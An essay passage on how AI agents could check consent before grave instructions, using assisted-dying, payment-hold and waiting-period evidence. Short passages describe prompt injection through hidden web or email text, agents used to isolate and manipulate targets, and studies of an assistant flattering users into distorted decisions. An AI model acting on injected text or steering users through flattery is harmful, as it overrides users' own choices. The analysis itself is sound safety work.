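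In real cases, pressure can be mixed with a person's own motives. A 36-year-old man joined a study of treatment for substance abuse after his boss suggested it. He rated the pressure five out of ten for both importance and unfairness. He also said that half his motivation was his own, and he was extremely pleased to be in the study.

People can also feel pressure that nobody is applying. A patient may believe her doctor will be angry if she refuses, when the doctor would not mind. Appelbaum and colleagues would not usually call her choice legally involuntary, but it rests on a mistake that the doctor can easily correct.

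American law presumes that a choice is voluntary, and the four-condition test would overturn that presumption only when all four conditions are clearly met. An agent needs much less evidence to ask a question.

### How assessors look for pressure

Appelbaum and colleagues suggest starting with an open question about what made the person decide. Most people give several reasons. The assessor picks out any that involve someone else's wishes, then finds out whether that person's influence was legitimate and how much it affected the decision. In 2009 they knew of no validated tool for the whole assessment. The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale has five questions about whether people feel that a decision was their own, but it does not identify who influenced them or whether the influence was legitimate.

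A careful assessor of an assisted-dying request sees the patient alone for at least part of the meeting, with an outside interpreter if the patient needs one. The assessor asks who cares for the patient, who handles the money, and what would happen at home if the patient changed her mind. Many assisted-dying laws also bar at least some beneficiaries from acting as witnesses.

An assessor who sees the patient alone should still listen to the family. A daughter may know that her father first mentioned dying a week after his new partner moved in. But the partner may also be the only person who has been kind to him, so the assessor has to treat what relatives say as evidence without assuming their conclusions are right.

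Coercive control is a pattern in which one person dominates another by isolating them, watching them, controlling their money and punishing disobedience. It is especially hard to see in one meeting because no single act has to look serious. At an appointment, the controlling partner may look like a devoted carer, and the patient may deny any problem because she has to go home with him. A doctor who has known her for years is more likely to notice that she has changed. But among people who died under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act in 2025, the median relationship between patient and doctor lasted four weeks, compared with nine weeks for those who died between 1998 and 2023, according to the Oregon Health Authority.

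### Patients who feel they are a burden

Doctors in Oregon report the end-of-life concerns of each patient who dies under the state's Death with Dignity Act, and a patient can have several. Being a burden on family, friends or caregivers was a concern for 159 of the 400 people who died under the act in 2025 (39.8%), and for 45.7% of all those who have died under it since 1998. In 2025, 89% were concerned about losing autonomy and 6% about the cost of treatment.

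BioEdge (2026), a bioethics news site, reports that three British researchers reviewed 25 years of Oregon data and found that a growing share of patients were concerned about being a burden. That rise did not continue in the latest figures. The share was 41.3% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025, both below the 1998–2023 average of 47.1%.

These figures do not measure how many patients were under pressure. The Canadian author Robert Munsch, who has dementia and Parkinson's disease, has applied for an assisted death. Unpublished's *Dementia patient gets MAID after family member 'brought forward' the request* reported that he said he feared waiting so long that his wife would be "stuck with me being a lump". A patient could say the same words out of love for a wife who has never complained, or because his wife complains every evening.

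A third patient may have absorbed the idea from how people generally talk about illness and disability. The equality assessment of the 2026 assisted-dying bill that Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published in August recognised that pressure need not come from other people. It also noted evidence that disabled people may be more prone to feeling like a burden, according to *Marginal groups more likely to be coerced into assisted suicide* by The Christian Institute, which campaigns against assisted dying.

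About two in five of the people who died under Oregon's Death with Dignity Act in 2025 had mentioned being a burden, so an agent that blocked every user who did so would have stopped them. An agent would do better to ask, "Has anyone said that to you, or is it something you worry about yourself?"

### Poverty, housing and isolation in Ontario

Ontario publishes unusually detailed evidence on the role of hardship in these requests. Nurse investigators in the Office of the Chief Coroner review every reported assisted death, and since January 2024 a committee of 16 people from law, medicine, social work and other fields has examined selected cases. In *Navigating Vulnerability in Non-Reasonably Foreseeable Natural Deaths* (2024), the office compares the 116 people who died on track 2 in 2023 with the roughly 4,500 who died on track 1.

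In the track 2 group, 28.4% (about 33 people) lived in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with 21.5% of the track 1 group. If the track 2 group had matched the general population, the figure would have been 20%, or about ten fewer people. The index measures neighbourhoods, so it cannot show whether any of the 33 was poor. Years of illness can also make people poor, so deprivation may be a result of the condition as well as a reason for the request. Track 1 covers nearly all assisted deaths, and its figure is close to the general population's.

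In every age group, people on track 2 were also more likely to live alone, though the gap was only about two percentage points for people in their eighties. They were less likely to name a spouse, sibling or child as next of kin (73% compared with 90%).

The committee discussed three of the track 2 deaths in detail. Mr A, in his forties, had inflammatory bowel disease, a history of mental illness and continuing problems with alcohol and opioids. He depended on his family for housing and money, and had declined several kinds of social support. During a psychiatric assessment, the psychiatrist asked whether he knew about assisted dying. The assessors recorded no input from his family, and the clinician who provided the assisted death drove him to where it took place.

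Some committee members thought that raising the subject with an isolated man who had been suicidal could be undue influence, because patients give a doctor's words great weight. Members with experience in both psychiatry and assisted dying replied that such a conversation can be well timed and clinically sound. The committee also disagreed about the lift, which some members felt might have hurried him towards death and others called compassionate.

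Ms B, in her fifties, had multiple chemical sensitivity syndrome and spent years looking for a home that did not make her ill. A tribunal awarded her money to renovate her flat, but the work did not solve the problem. One remaining option was a small hypoallergenic space. Her isolation contributed greatly to her request. Many members would not have found her eligible, because they thought her request stemmed from an unmet social need or a psychiatric problem. Most still doubted that different housing would have ended her suffering.

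Mr C, also in his forties, was paralysed in a road accident and lived in a care facility, away from his young children. He had an assisted death within two years of the accident. A few members thought he needed longer to adjust, and that support from people with similar injuries might have helped. Others pointed to his untreatable skin wounds and argued against a fixed adjustment period for everyone.

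The coroner's office chose these cases to provoke discussion and does not present them as typical. It has found concerns in only a small number of assisted deaths, though it says the themes are "not uncommon" in its reviews.

None of the three accounts describes a relative forcing anyone. The closest case comes from a later committee report on people who died on the day they asked for an assisted death or the day after. Coelho (2025), a doctor who sits on the committee and criticises Canada's system, described the case in an account that the opposition campaigner Alex Schadenberg has reposted. A woman in her eighties told an assessor she preferred palliative care for personal and religious reasons. The next day her spouse, worn out from caring for her, took her to an emergency department, which sent her home. An exhausted spouse is not necessarily coercive, but assessors would need to know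 why she changed her mind so soon and who was in the room when she did.

### Why proven coercion is rare

Neither Oregon's annual summary nor the three Ontario case reviews records a proven case of coercion. The Oregon Health Authority referred no doctors to the state medical board in 2025, but those referrals concern failures to report, so they can't show whether anyone was pressured at home.

One explanation is that coercion is rare and the checks catch most of it. Two doctors examine each patient, witnesses attest, and coercing a patient is a serious crime. The people who use Oregon's law also don't seem obviously powerless. Of those who died in 2025, half had at least a bachelor's degree, 92% were in hospice care, and 94% of those whose doctors reported this had told their families.

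Opponents believe the checks cannot detect pressure. *Disturbing Data Analyzing Oregon's 2025 Death with Dignity Act Report* (2026), by Americans United for Life, points out that 21% of patients, excluding 90 for whom the information is missing, had no professional or volunteer with them when they took the medication. This means no outsider was there to notice pressure from relatives, though it does not prove there was any. BioEdge adds that Oregon destroys the source records after each annual report, so researchers cannot check them later.

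Later review can miss pressure in a similar way. Ontario's reviewers ask a representative of the dead person whether they had any concerns, according to the *2023 Medical Assistance in Dying (MAiD) Review Team Annual Report*, but a representative who applied the pressure will answer no.

Suppose that 10 of 400 patients had been coerced and reviewers had a one-in-ten chance of recognising each case. They would miss all ten about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). We can therefore conclude little from a record with no reported cases until someone measures how often reviewers recognise pressure when it is present.

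Researchers could test how well assessors detect pressure by having actors play patients, some of them under pressure from a relative, and counting how many of those the assessors identify. Governments could also publish the number of requests that doctors refuse because they suspect pressure. Oregon's summary counts only people who received prescriptions, so it leaves out the cases in which the safeguard worked and a doctor turned away a coerced patient.

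Officials have not always wanted to collect such evidence. Baroness Falkner complained that the government's equality assessment of the first English bill dealt mainly with access to assisted dying and neglected the risk of coercion, a complaint the minister's reply acknowledges (Merron, 2026).

### The disability-rights objection

Many disabled people's organisations object to assisted dying because, they say, society can push a person into it by withholding what would make her life bearable. She may find life intolerable because she lacks a carer, a suitable home or company. When she asks to die, the assessors see an adult with capacity whom nobody has threatened, and they approve the request. Checking for a coercive relative cannot address this objection.

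*Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) bill* (2025) explains why the UK Deaf and Disabled People's Monitoring Coalition, a secular network of organisations led by disabled people, could not support the English bill. In a separate paper, the coalition accused the government of accepting at face value that the bill's safeguards against coercion would work (UK DDPO Monitoring Coalition, 2025). The bill included training for doctors on domestic abuse, but training does not provide housing or care.

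Many terminally ill people meet the Equality Act's definition of disability, which is an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on daily activities. Supporters often reply that a law for terminally ill people does not concern disabled people, a division that Dr Griffiths, a witness quoted in Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2025), called "nonsensical". *An Equal Opportunity to Live*, by the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, adds that disabled, female and elderly people suffer more abuse, so private coercion and social deprivation threaten the same people.

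The main reply is that refusing the request does not fix the circumstances behind it. If assessors had turned Ms B away, she would still have had the same illness and the same flat, with one fewer option. Some members of the Ontario committee took this view, and thought that policy failures should not bar a person from assisted dying as long as there had been reasonable attempts to obtain services. Others answered that assisted dying should not be the solution to those failures.

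Objectors can also say that a new option affects people who don't want it. Once assisted dying is available, a disabled woman may feel she has to justify staying alive, to her relatives or to herself, and a government may treat building accessible homes as less urgent. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, and they matter more for deciding whether to pass a law than for deciding whether one person has consented.

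In 2025 Britain's equality regulator, the EHRC, proposed that assessors consider whether social attitudes or a lack of services were pushing a person towards death, without banning requests from people in hardship. This goes further than the four conditions of Appelbaum and colleagues, under which hardship rarely makes a choice involuntary. Both positions can be right about the same person, because her consent may be valid even though others failed her badly.

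An agent can act on this without settling the dispute. If a dialysis patient wants to cancel treatment because he can't afford the taxis, the agent should find out whether the clinic runs a patient transport service and offer to book it. If he still wants to stop, his poverty is no reason to treat his choice as invalid.

### Who is giving the instruction

An assessor in a consulting room knows who is speaking, but an agent may be able to tell only that a message came from the user's account. The user's nephew could have typed it using her phone passcode, or she could have typed it while he told her what to write.

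Many disabled people rely on a carer to type for them, so a carer's involvement doesn't prove abuse, and an agent that refused to work with carers would exclude the users who need it most. But the agent has to distinguish between a carer who passes on the user's decision and one who makes it. The headline case in Unpublished's report involved an Ontario patient with dementia whose family member had "brought forward" the request for an assisted death, and assessors then had to establish what the patient wanted. An agent could establish what its user wants by asking to hear from them directly, in whatever way they normally communicate.

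The instruction may come from text that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, which the agent can mistake for an order when it reads it. This is called prompt injection. If the agent moves the savings because of such text, there is no consent to assess, since the user never made a choice. The remedy is mostly technical. The software should record where each instruction came from and prevent text in a page, email or document from starting a grave action.

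A fingerprint or face scan before the action confirms only who the user is. It helps against a stranger with a stolen phone, but not when the user's partner is standing behind her and pressuring her.

The person applying the pressure may have an agent too. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) describes how agents can help someone keep up a false identity, deepen a target's emotional dependence, isolate the target from others and prepare to extract something later. Existing safety tests often evaluate each output separately, so they can miss a scheme made up of harmless-looking messages. In the savings case, the user might have spent three months talking to an affectionate "investor" whose agent kept track of personal details such as birthdays. The user's own agent would see an ordinary transfer unless it also looked at what came before, such as daily messages from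 a new contact and fewer conversations with old friends.

### The agent as a source of influence

A user may also have reached the decision by talking to the agent. An agent that agrees with every idea, praises the user's judgement or becomes the user's main confidant can steer a choice without anyone intending it. Manzini and colleagues point out that human-like conversation, memory and long use encourage attachment to an agent, even in users who know it is a machine.

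*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often this happens. The researchers, two of the four from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used a tool that classifies and summarises conversations without researchers having to read them. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", on their potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. A conversation had high potential for distorted action if, for example, the user kept handing over important personal decisions to the assistant.

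About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rate of moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion varied widely by subject, from about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle to about 5% on health and under 1% on software development.

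The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, and found signs of distorted action in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or roughly 270. Some of these users had sent messages that the assistant wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The count is probably too low, because people who regret following an assistant's advice do not always come back to tell it.

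These ratings are approximate. The model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale one level can separate "mild" from "moderate". In addition, the study examined a chat assistant, whose users had to act on its advice themselves.

Two of the findings make consent especially hard to check. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average, so a user's satisfaction is not evidence that the agent hasn't influenced the decision. Distortion was also more common among users who were vulnerable, attached to the assistant, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority, which means that the people most likely to need protection from the agent's influence are also the most open to it. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

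The study is observational, so it cannot show that the assistant's flattery caused anyone's decision. The assistant most often distorted beliefs by validating what users already thought, and users often asked for that validation. Randomised experiments can test causation, and researchers have begun to run them with assistants deliberately built to manipulate people's financial and personal choices. An agent that merely tries to please would need a different experiment, in which users consider the same risky transfer with either a flattering or a neutral agent, and researchers compare how many go ahead.

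In September 2026 the Australian politician Andrew Hastie told a parliamentary inquiry about a terminally ill constituent who had told a chatbot that they were considering assisted dying. The chatbot's replies included "Congratulations!" and "that is wonderful news!", according to AAP's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026). This is one second-hand account, and AAP does not report which chatbot it was or whether the replies affected the constituent's decision. But the constituent had said only that they were considering assisted dying, and the chatbot carelessly celebrated that option. Alarm or an immediate plea to reconsider would have pushed them the other way. A neutral reply would have asked what they wanted to talk about.

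The agent's influence fits the four conditions badly, because Appelbaum and colleagues require the deliberate action of another person, and often nobody intends an agent to flatter its user into a bad investment. PromptRiskDB, a database of AI risks, quotes an argument that such influence can undermine the user's autonomy even when neither the AI nor its developers meant to manipulate anyone. The intention requirement makes sense for courts, which have to decide whether somebody did wrong. An agent has to decide whether it can rely on a "yes" that it helped to produce. If its own flattery or errors produced the "yes", it should not rely on it, whether or not anyone intended them.

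### Checks an agent could run

The agent can run most of these checks in a minute or two, and few users will need all of them.

| What the agent checks | What would raise doubt | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Where the instruction came from | It first appeared in an email or web page | Ignore it and tell the user |
| Who is giving it | A new device, or a carer writing in the first person | Ask to hear from the user directly |
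| Why the user wants it | "He says it's for the best" | Ask what the user would do if it were entirely up to them |
| Who gains | The money goes to someone the user met last month | Name the beneficiary and ask how the user knows them |
| What circumstances lie behind it | "I can't afford the taxis" | Look for practical help before acting |
| What the agent itself has said | Praise, hurry or missing alternatives | Correct it and ask again |

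Questions about other people can endanger the user. A controlling partner who reads her messages may punish her if the agent asks, "Is someone forcing you to do this?" The agent should ask every user who gives a grave instruction the same neutral questions, so that the questions don't look like an accusation. It should also keep any suspicion out of notifications and shared histories. A user who can't write freely may be able to speak freely on a call at a time she chooses.

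To review its own messages, the agent needs the full record of the conversations that led to the instruction. It first checks who raised the idea, because a user who has asked about stopping dialysis since the spring differs from one who had never mentioned it until the agent listed it as an option. The agent then checks whether it described the alternatives fairly, including doing nothing, and whether it praised the plan or the user, invented a deadline, or discouraged the user from talking to anyone else. A separate model should read the record, because a model that did not identify its flattery as a problem when writing it may also miss it on review.

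Suppose the review in the savings case finds that the user first asked about investing 5% of his savings. The agent called this "a smart move", and he suggested 20%. The agent praised his confidence, and by 3 a.m. he wanted to invest everything. The agent should tell him, "You started with 5%. I encouraged you to go higher, and I had no good reason to." It should set out the risks again and ask how much he wants to invest, without suggesting a figure.

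His answer is also evidence of whether the agent's influence caused the choice. If he goes back to 5%, the flattery probably influenced his earlier instruction a good deal. If he still wants to invest everything, the flattery may have made no difference, or he may now be too committed to back down in the same conversation.

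## Waiting periods and repeated requests

A capacity test and a check for pressure both assess the user at a single moment. The sleepless investor might pass both at 3 a.m. and still find the plan absurd by midday. The simplest way to find out whether a user will change their mind is to wait and ask again, as Oregon does by requiring a second spoken request.

### What a delay can test

A delay tests whether a wish is settled. If a user gives an instruction on Tuesday and repeats it on Friday, after sleeping, eating and talking to other people, it probably did not come from a passing mood.

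How much can be learned from a wait depends on how long the temporary state usually lasts. If half of the people in a state recover within its half-life *h*, and recovery continues at the same rate, the share still in that state after a wait of *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The half-lives below are invented, and real recoveries are less regular.

| What lies behind the instruction | Half-life | Still present after 1 day | After 3 days | After 14 days |
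|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | 12 hours | 25% | 2% | Almost never |
| Shock at bad news | 3 days | 79% | 50% | 4% |
| An episode of mania | 30 days | 98% | 93% | 72% |
| A fixed delusion, or a partner who never lets up | None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, a one-day wait would outlast most cases of exhaustion and hardly any of mania.

A waiting period does not help detect an influence that persists throughout it. A husband who is pressuring his wife to stop her treatment can keep pressuring her during the wait. A man with a fixed delusion that his bank is poisoning him may want for years to empty his account. The wife and the man with the delusion would both repeat their instructions, and a careless reviewer might take the repetition as proof of valid consent.

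A change of mind doesn't prove that the first instruction was invalid, because people with full capacity often reconsider. In such cases the delay is still useful because it has saved the user from a regret, but it hasn't revealed a failure of consent.

### How much wishes change

A dying person's wish to go on living can change within a day. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* describes this "will to live" as partly rational and partly not, and links its loss to uncontrolled symptoms. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The median change was under 10 millimetres over both 12 hours and 30 days, but patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days.

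The will to live was steady most of the time, with occasional large swings. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general wellbeing predicted it best. Doctors can often relieve some of these, and a waiting period tests the wish better if somebody treats the breathlessness during it.

A person can briefly lose the will to live without asking for help to die. *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Terminally Ill Patients and Their Caregivers* (Emanuel, Fairclough and Emanuel, 2000) examines something closer to a request. Of the 988 terminally ill Americans interviewed, 10.6% had seriously considered euthanasia or assisted suicide for themselves. At a second interview some months later, about half of those patients had stopped considering it, and almost as many others had started.

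Formal requests for assisted dying look much more stable than the thoughts about it that Emanuel and colleagues recorded. Health Canada's sixth annual report counted 22,535 requests in 2024, and only 692 people (3%) withdrew theirs, though some who died early might have withdrawn later.

Suicidal crises are often short. Many people who survive an attempt say that the most dangerous period lasted hours or even minutes, and long-term studies generally find that around nine in ten survivors do not later die by suicide. Survivors' memories may be inaccurate, and their experience may differ from that of people who died. Even so, these findings are a strong reason for an agent never to act on a grave instruction given in such a crisis, and to help the user reach a person instead.

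It is disputed whether these findings apply to terminally ill people who ask for an assisted death. *Mental Capacity Law and Policy's Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026) argues that the tools for identifying suicidal thoughts and a wish to hasten death are essentially identical, and that the first response to both is the same. That is a good reason to offer both groups the same help at the start, but it does not show that both kinds of wish last equally long. Canada's low withdrawal rate suggests that they often don't.

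### Handgun waiting periods

The best evidence that a delay by itself can save lives comes from American laws that make handgun buyers wait to collect their purchase. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in state policy since 1970 to estimate that these laws reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%.

A state that chooses to introduce a waiting period may be changing in other ways too, so the researchers also examined the Brady Act, a 1994 federal law that imposed a temporary waiting period on only some states. *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017) reports that gun homicides in those states fell by 17% on average and gun suicides by about 6%. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) gives the study's highest estimate for the fall in suicides, 11%, and adds that existing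 waiting-period laws prevent about 750 gun homicides a year.

The suicide figure is smaller and less certain than the homicide figure, but it is the relevant one for a consent check because homicide harms somebody else. The study counts deaths, so it can't show how many buyers changed their minds. Still, these laws had their effect without anyone judging which buyers were at risk. That is encouraging, because an agent can enforce a waiting period far more reliably than it can recognise mania.

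### The cost to people whose wish is settled

Of the 22,535 Canadian requests in 2024, 4,017 (18%) ended because the person died of another cause first. Most requests are on track 1, which has no statutory wait, so waiting periods explain few of these deaths. Some of these people may have wanted approval mainly as reassurance. Still, the figure shows that people in this position often die before their request is carried out, even where the law adds no delay.

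Others live through the wait but lose capacity, usually because of delirium, sedation or the illness itself. Canada's original law made patients wait ten days after signing the request, unless death or loss of capacity was imminent. Clinicians reported that some patients refused pain relief during the wait because they feared it would leave them unable to give final consent. The government also concluded that most people had thought hard before they signed, so the wait mainly prolonged their suffering. In 2021, Parliament abolished it for patients whose deaths were foreseeable.

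Oregon kept its waiting period but in 2020 added the exemption for patients close to death. Supporters argued that patients who asked late were dying before they could complete the process. The exemption removes the wait for the patients most likely to become delirious, which makes the remaining capacity checks more important.

### Same-day and next-day deaths in Ontario

Ontario has no minimum wait for assisted deaths on track 1. In 2023, 65 people there had an assisted death on the day they asked for it and 154 on the day after, according to Right To Life UK's *Same-day assisted suicide in Canada, report reveals*. The organisation campaigns against assisted dying, but its figures come from the report of the province's death review committee. The Western Standard, a Canadian news site, reported that all 219 were on track 1. They made up about one in twenty of Ontario's track 1 deaths that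 year.

One was the woman in her eighties with complications from heart surgery. She had told an assessor she preferred palliative care, and the next day her exhausted spouse took her to an emergency department. Coelho writes that the sudden change worried the first assessor, who asked to see her again the following day. The clinician providing the assisted death considered the case too urgent to wait, and the woman died that evening. Zeale's *Physician warns patients being rushed to euthanasia through MAiD program* reports that most of the committee thought she had been given too little time and evaluation. The emergency department had judged her well enough to go home, so waiting one more day would probably have done her little harm, and the first assessor could have asked what had changed.

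Delay would not have helped another patient, a man in his seventies with cancer. He asked for an assisted death five days after entering hospital, then deteriorated rapidly and became delirious. By Coelho's account, an assessor withheld his sedation, roused him, and accepted a mouthed "yes" and some nods as evidence of capacity. His capacity was unlikely to improve by the next day, so if those signs were too weak to rely on, the assessor had to refuse rather than wait.

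Someone who dies soon after requesting assisted dying has not necessarily decided rashly. They may have discussed it with their family for a year and signed the form only in their last week, so the date of the request is a poor guide to how long they had wanted it. Coelho also notes that same-day and next-day deaths cluster in Western Ontario, and suspects that some clinicians there may be predisposed to approve patients quickly. Differences in local services could produce the same pattern, but Western Ontario is still an obvious place for reviewers to look.

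### Holds on payments

Banks and brokers can already hold a customer's money while they investigate an instruction they find suspicious, even when the customer has full authority over the account. An agent would need a similar procedure.

The main American rule is *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, in force since 2018 and issued by FINRA, the body that oversees brokerage firms in the United States. It covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults if the firm reasonably believes an impairment makes them unable to protect their own interests. If the firm reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting such a customer, it may hold a payment or a trade. It must immediately begin an internal review and, within two business days, notify the customer's trusted contact and everyone authorised to use the account, except anyone it suspects.

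The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm may add 10 more only if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 only if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court.

*FINRA's Regulatory Notice 26-02* (2026) proposed a shorter hold for customers of any age, a "speed bump" of up to five business days when a firm reasonably believes the customer is the target of fraud. The version FINRA filed in August raised the limit to ten days (FINRA, 2026). Fraudsters commonly create a false sense of urgency or isolate their victims, so the firm would use the time to talk to the customer away from the fraudster and explain how the suspected scam works.

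In the UK, banks and other payment firms have had a similar power to delay payments since October 2024. According to *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), published by their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, the firm must establish by the end of the next business day reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment is only a reason to look further, because even customers with predictable habits sometimes make one. The firm may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide, and must send the money as soon as it establishes that it should.

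| | US Rule 2165 | Proposed US speed bump | UK payment delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People aged 65 or over, and adults with certain impairments | Customers of any age | People paying in sterling within the UK |
| What the firm must suspect | Financial exploitation | Fraud | Fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer |
| Longest hold without an outside order | 55 business days; FINRA proposes 145 | 10 business days | To the end of the fourth business day after the order |
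| Must the firm use it? | No | No | No |

Customers bear much of the harm when a firm wrongly delays a transaction. A UK firm must cover interest and late-payment charges caused by the delay, but not profit from a missed investment. FINRA lists missed opportunities, resentment and customers moving their money elsewhere among the likely harms, and says it cannot estimate their size. The American Securities Association, a trade group, warned that long holds could lock older people out of their accounts, according to InvestmentNews' *American Securities Association urges tweaks to FINRA elder‑fraud proposal* (2026).

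Long holds exist because investigations are slow. In a 2020 FINRA survey, 53% of firms said they had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days. An agent that only needs to check whether its user still wants something after a night's sleep can use a much shorter hold.

### Whether payment holds work

The best evaluation is *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022). By 2020, thirty American states had let financial professionals delay suspicious payments from older clients' accounts and speak to a trusted contact. The states adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare places with the laws to places that did not yet have them.

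Reports of elder financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% in the second. A standard deviation measures how much the monthly counts vary, so these are small changes and do not mean that 7% of the abuse stopped. *Deputization* (2020), an earlier version of the study, estimated that suspected cases fell by 4% to 6%.

Financial crimes against older people also fell in police data, which a change in reporting by financial firms would not explain. This makes it less likely that reports fell only because phone calls cleared up more suspicions. The fall in crimes was larger for high-value crimes and in places where older people were more isolated.

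These results can't show what the delay alone achieved, because the laws introduced both powers together. Alabama's securities regulator told the researchers that nine cases in ten were handled by contacting the trusted person, and that a hold was the last resort. Even less evidence supports the UK power. The main official evaluation of the country's policies on payment scams, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), covers refunds to victims and the publication of fraud data, but not payment delays.

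Both countries' rules also apply only when the firm suspects someone else of wrongdoing. A firm could hold the sleepless investor's transfer if it suspected that a fraudster had talked him into it, but neither rule would apply if the transfer was his own idea, however poor his judgement was that night. An agent would need another basis for the delay, and the best one is the user's agreement. FINRA notes that some firms already rely on account agreement terms to hold suspicious payments. An agent could ask its user during set-up, on an ordinary day, which instructions it should delay and for how long.

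### How an agent could delay an act

The agent should accept the instruction, prepare everything, and schedule the final step for a stated time. It should tell the user when that step will happen, why it is waiting, and that one word will cancel it. This is less insulting than a refusal, and a user whose wish is settled knows when it will be carried out. The agent should carry on with everything else as normal. FINRA's existing guidance lets firms restrict a whole account only if they still let legitimate payments through, such as regular bills. An agent that delays a savings transfer should likewise still pay the rent.

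Before the scheduled time, the agent asks again in a new session. The model that asks should not see the first conversation, or it may continue in the same enthusiastic tone. It should ask an open question, such as "What would you like to do with your retirement savings?", because "Shall I go ahead as planned?" encourages anyone who dislikes backing down to say yes. A separate program can then compare the two answers and check for earlier failed attempts.

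The agent should limit how many times it asks and tell the user the limit in advance. A user who has confirmed a decision twice and is asked a fifth time may give up out of fatigue, which is a wrong block even though the agent never refused.

The delay should grow with the severity of the harm and with how hard it is to undo, but it should also take into account the harm of waiting. Let *p* be the chance that one more day would change the user's mind, *L* the loss they would then avoid, and *c* the harm that day's delay would do them. The agent should wait another day only if *pL* is greater than *c*. Suppose the user stands to lose £100,000 and a day's delay costs them £100. If *p* is 2% on the first day, the expected saving is £2,000, so the agent should wait. Once the user is no longer exhausted and *p* has fallen to 0.05%, the expected saving is £50 and the agent should stop waiting.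 Nobody can measure *p* this precisely, but the formula shows why the delay should end, and why a dying person, for whom *c* is enormous, should wait very little.

| Instruction | What the agent can do at once | Possible delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only copies of family photographs | Move them out of sight | 30 days | Permanent, but waiting costs almost nothing |
| Move all retirement savings | Prepare the transfer | Until the user has slept, then up to two more days | Grave and permanent; the price may move |
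| Cancel all dialysis | Offer to contact the clinic | One day | Possibly fatal, but the user can stay away from any session meanwhile |
| Book assessors for an assisted death | Book them | None | Assessors will examine the request, and time may be short |

No trial has tested these suggested lengths. The agent should also consider how long the user has already held the wish. The dialysis patient who wrote to their kidney doctor in March about stopping by winter has already waited longer than any agent would ask. If the records show that, and the patient's answers today raise no other doubt, the agent has little reason to make them wait another day.

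### The savings case

At 3 a.m. the agent could reply, "I've prepared the transfer and can send it on Thursday at noon. It's all your retirement money and I can't get it back afterwards, so I'd like to ask you again once you've slept. You can cancel at any time." If the user wants to invest something that night, the agent could offer to move a small amount he can afford to lose. It would then have to keep a running total, since he could otherwise move everything in a series of small transfers.

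The wait should depend more on whether he has slept than on how many hours have passed. If he is still sending messages at 5 a.m. on Wednesday and again on Thursday, the reason for doubt will still be there at noon. The agent should tell him this and postpone once, saying for how long. If he still hasn't slept by then, more waiting is unlikely to help and he needs to talk to a person.

Suppose instead that he sleeps for nine hours and answers on Wednesday afternoon that he wants to invest only a tenth. The agent cancels the large transfer and prepares the small one. If he still wants to invest everything, explains what he could lose and says what he would live on, the agent should follow the FCA's rule for banks and send the money without waiting for Thursday. If the price has risen in the meantime, the agent should admit that the delay cost him money.

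The user may object that the offer closes at midnight. A false deadline is a standard sign of fraud, so the agent can spend a few minutes checking whether this one is real. If it is, the waiting period amounts to a refusal. The agent should tell him this plainly and leave him free to make the transfer himself, which still takes time and may lead him to speak to someone at his pension provider.

### Users who turn to another agent

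Any user who dislikes the wait can give the same instruction to a different agent. Banks already have this problem. Firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts a fraudster may make a refused payment through another provider. The FCA replied that the rules allow a firm to try to talk the customer out of this, though persuasion won't stop a determined customer.

However, many people will not bother to switch. A new agent needs access to the pension account, and the user may feel less urgency by the time they have found the password and passed the security checks. The handgun laws reduced deaths even though a determined buyer could often find a private seller, to whom the Brady Act's waiting period did not apply. If half of the users who would have changed their minds go elsewhere, the delay still protects the other half. Many of those who switch will have a settled wish that the first agent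 was wrong to block, so switching corrects the mistake. But some will be manic or deceived, and very persistent.

It is more reliable for the pension provider to impose the delay. If the provider holds any transfer of a customer's entire savings for a day, the same wait applies to every agent. UK guidance already moves in this direction by expecting banks to treat payments made through a third-party payment service like those a customer makes directly, unless they have objective, evidenced reasons not to. Similarly, a clinic could phone any patient who cancels all their dialysis, whichever software sent the cancellation.

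Competition between agents also limits how long each one can sensibly wait. An agent that holds transfers for a month will lose users to agents that run no checks, and those agents will have no record of the first message at 3 a.m.

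## Second assessors, trusted contacts and later review

An agent that waits and asks again gets a second answer from the same user, but an assessor who misjudged the first answer may also misjudge the second. A second assessor can catch such mistakes, though fewer of them if the two assessors are often wrong about the same people.

### Why independence matters

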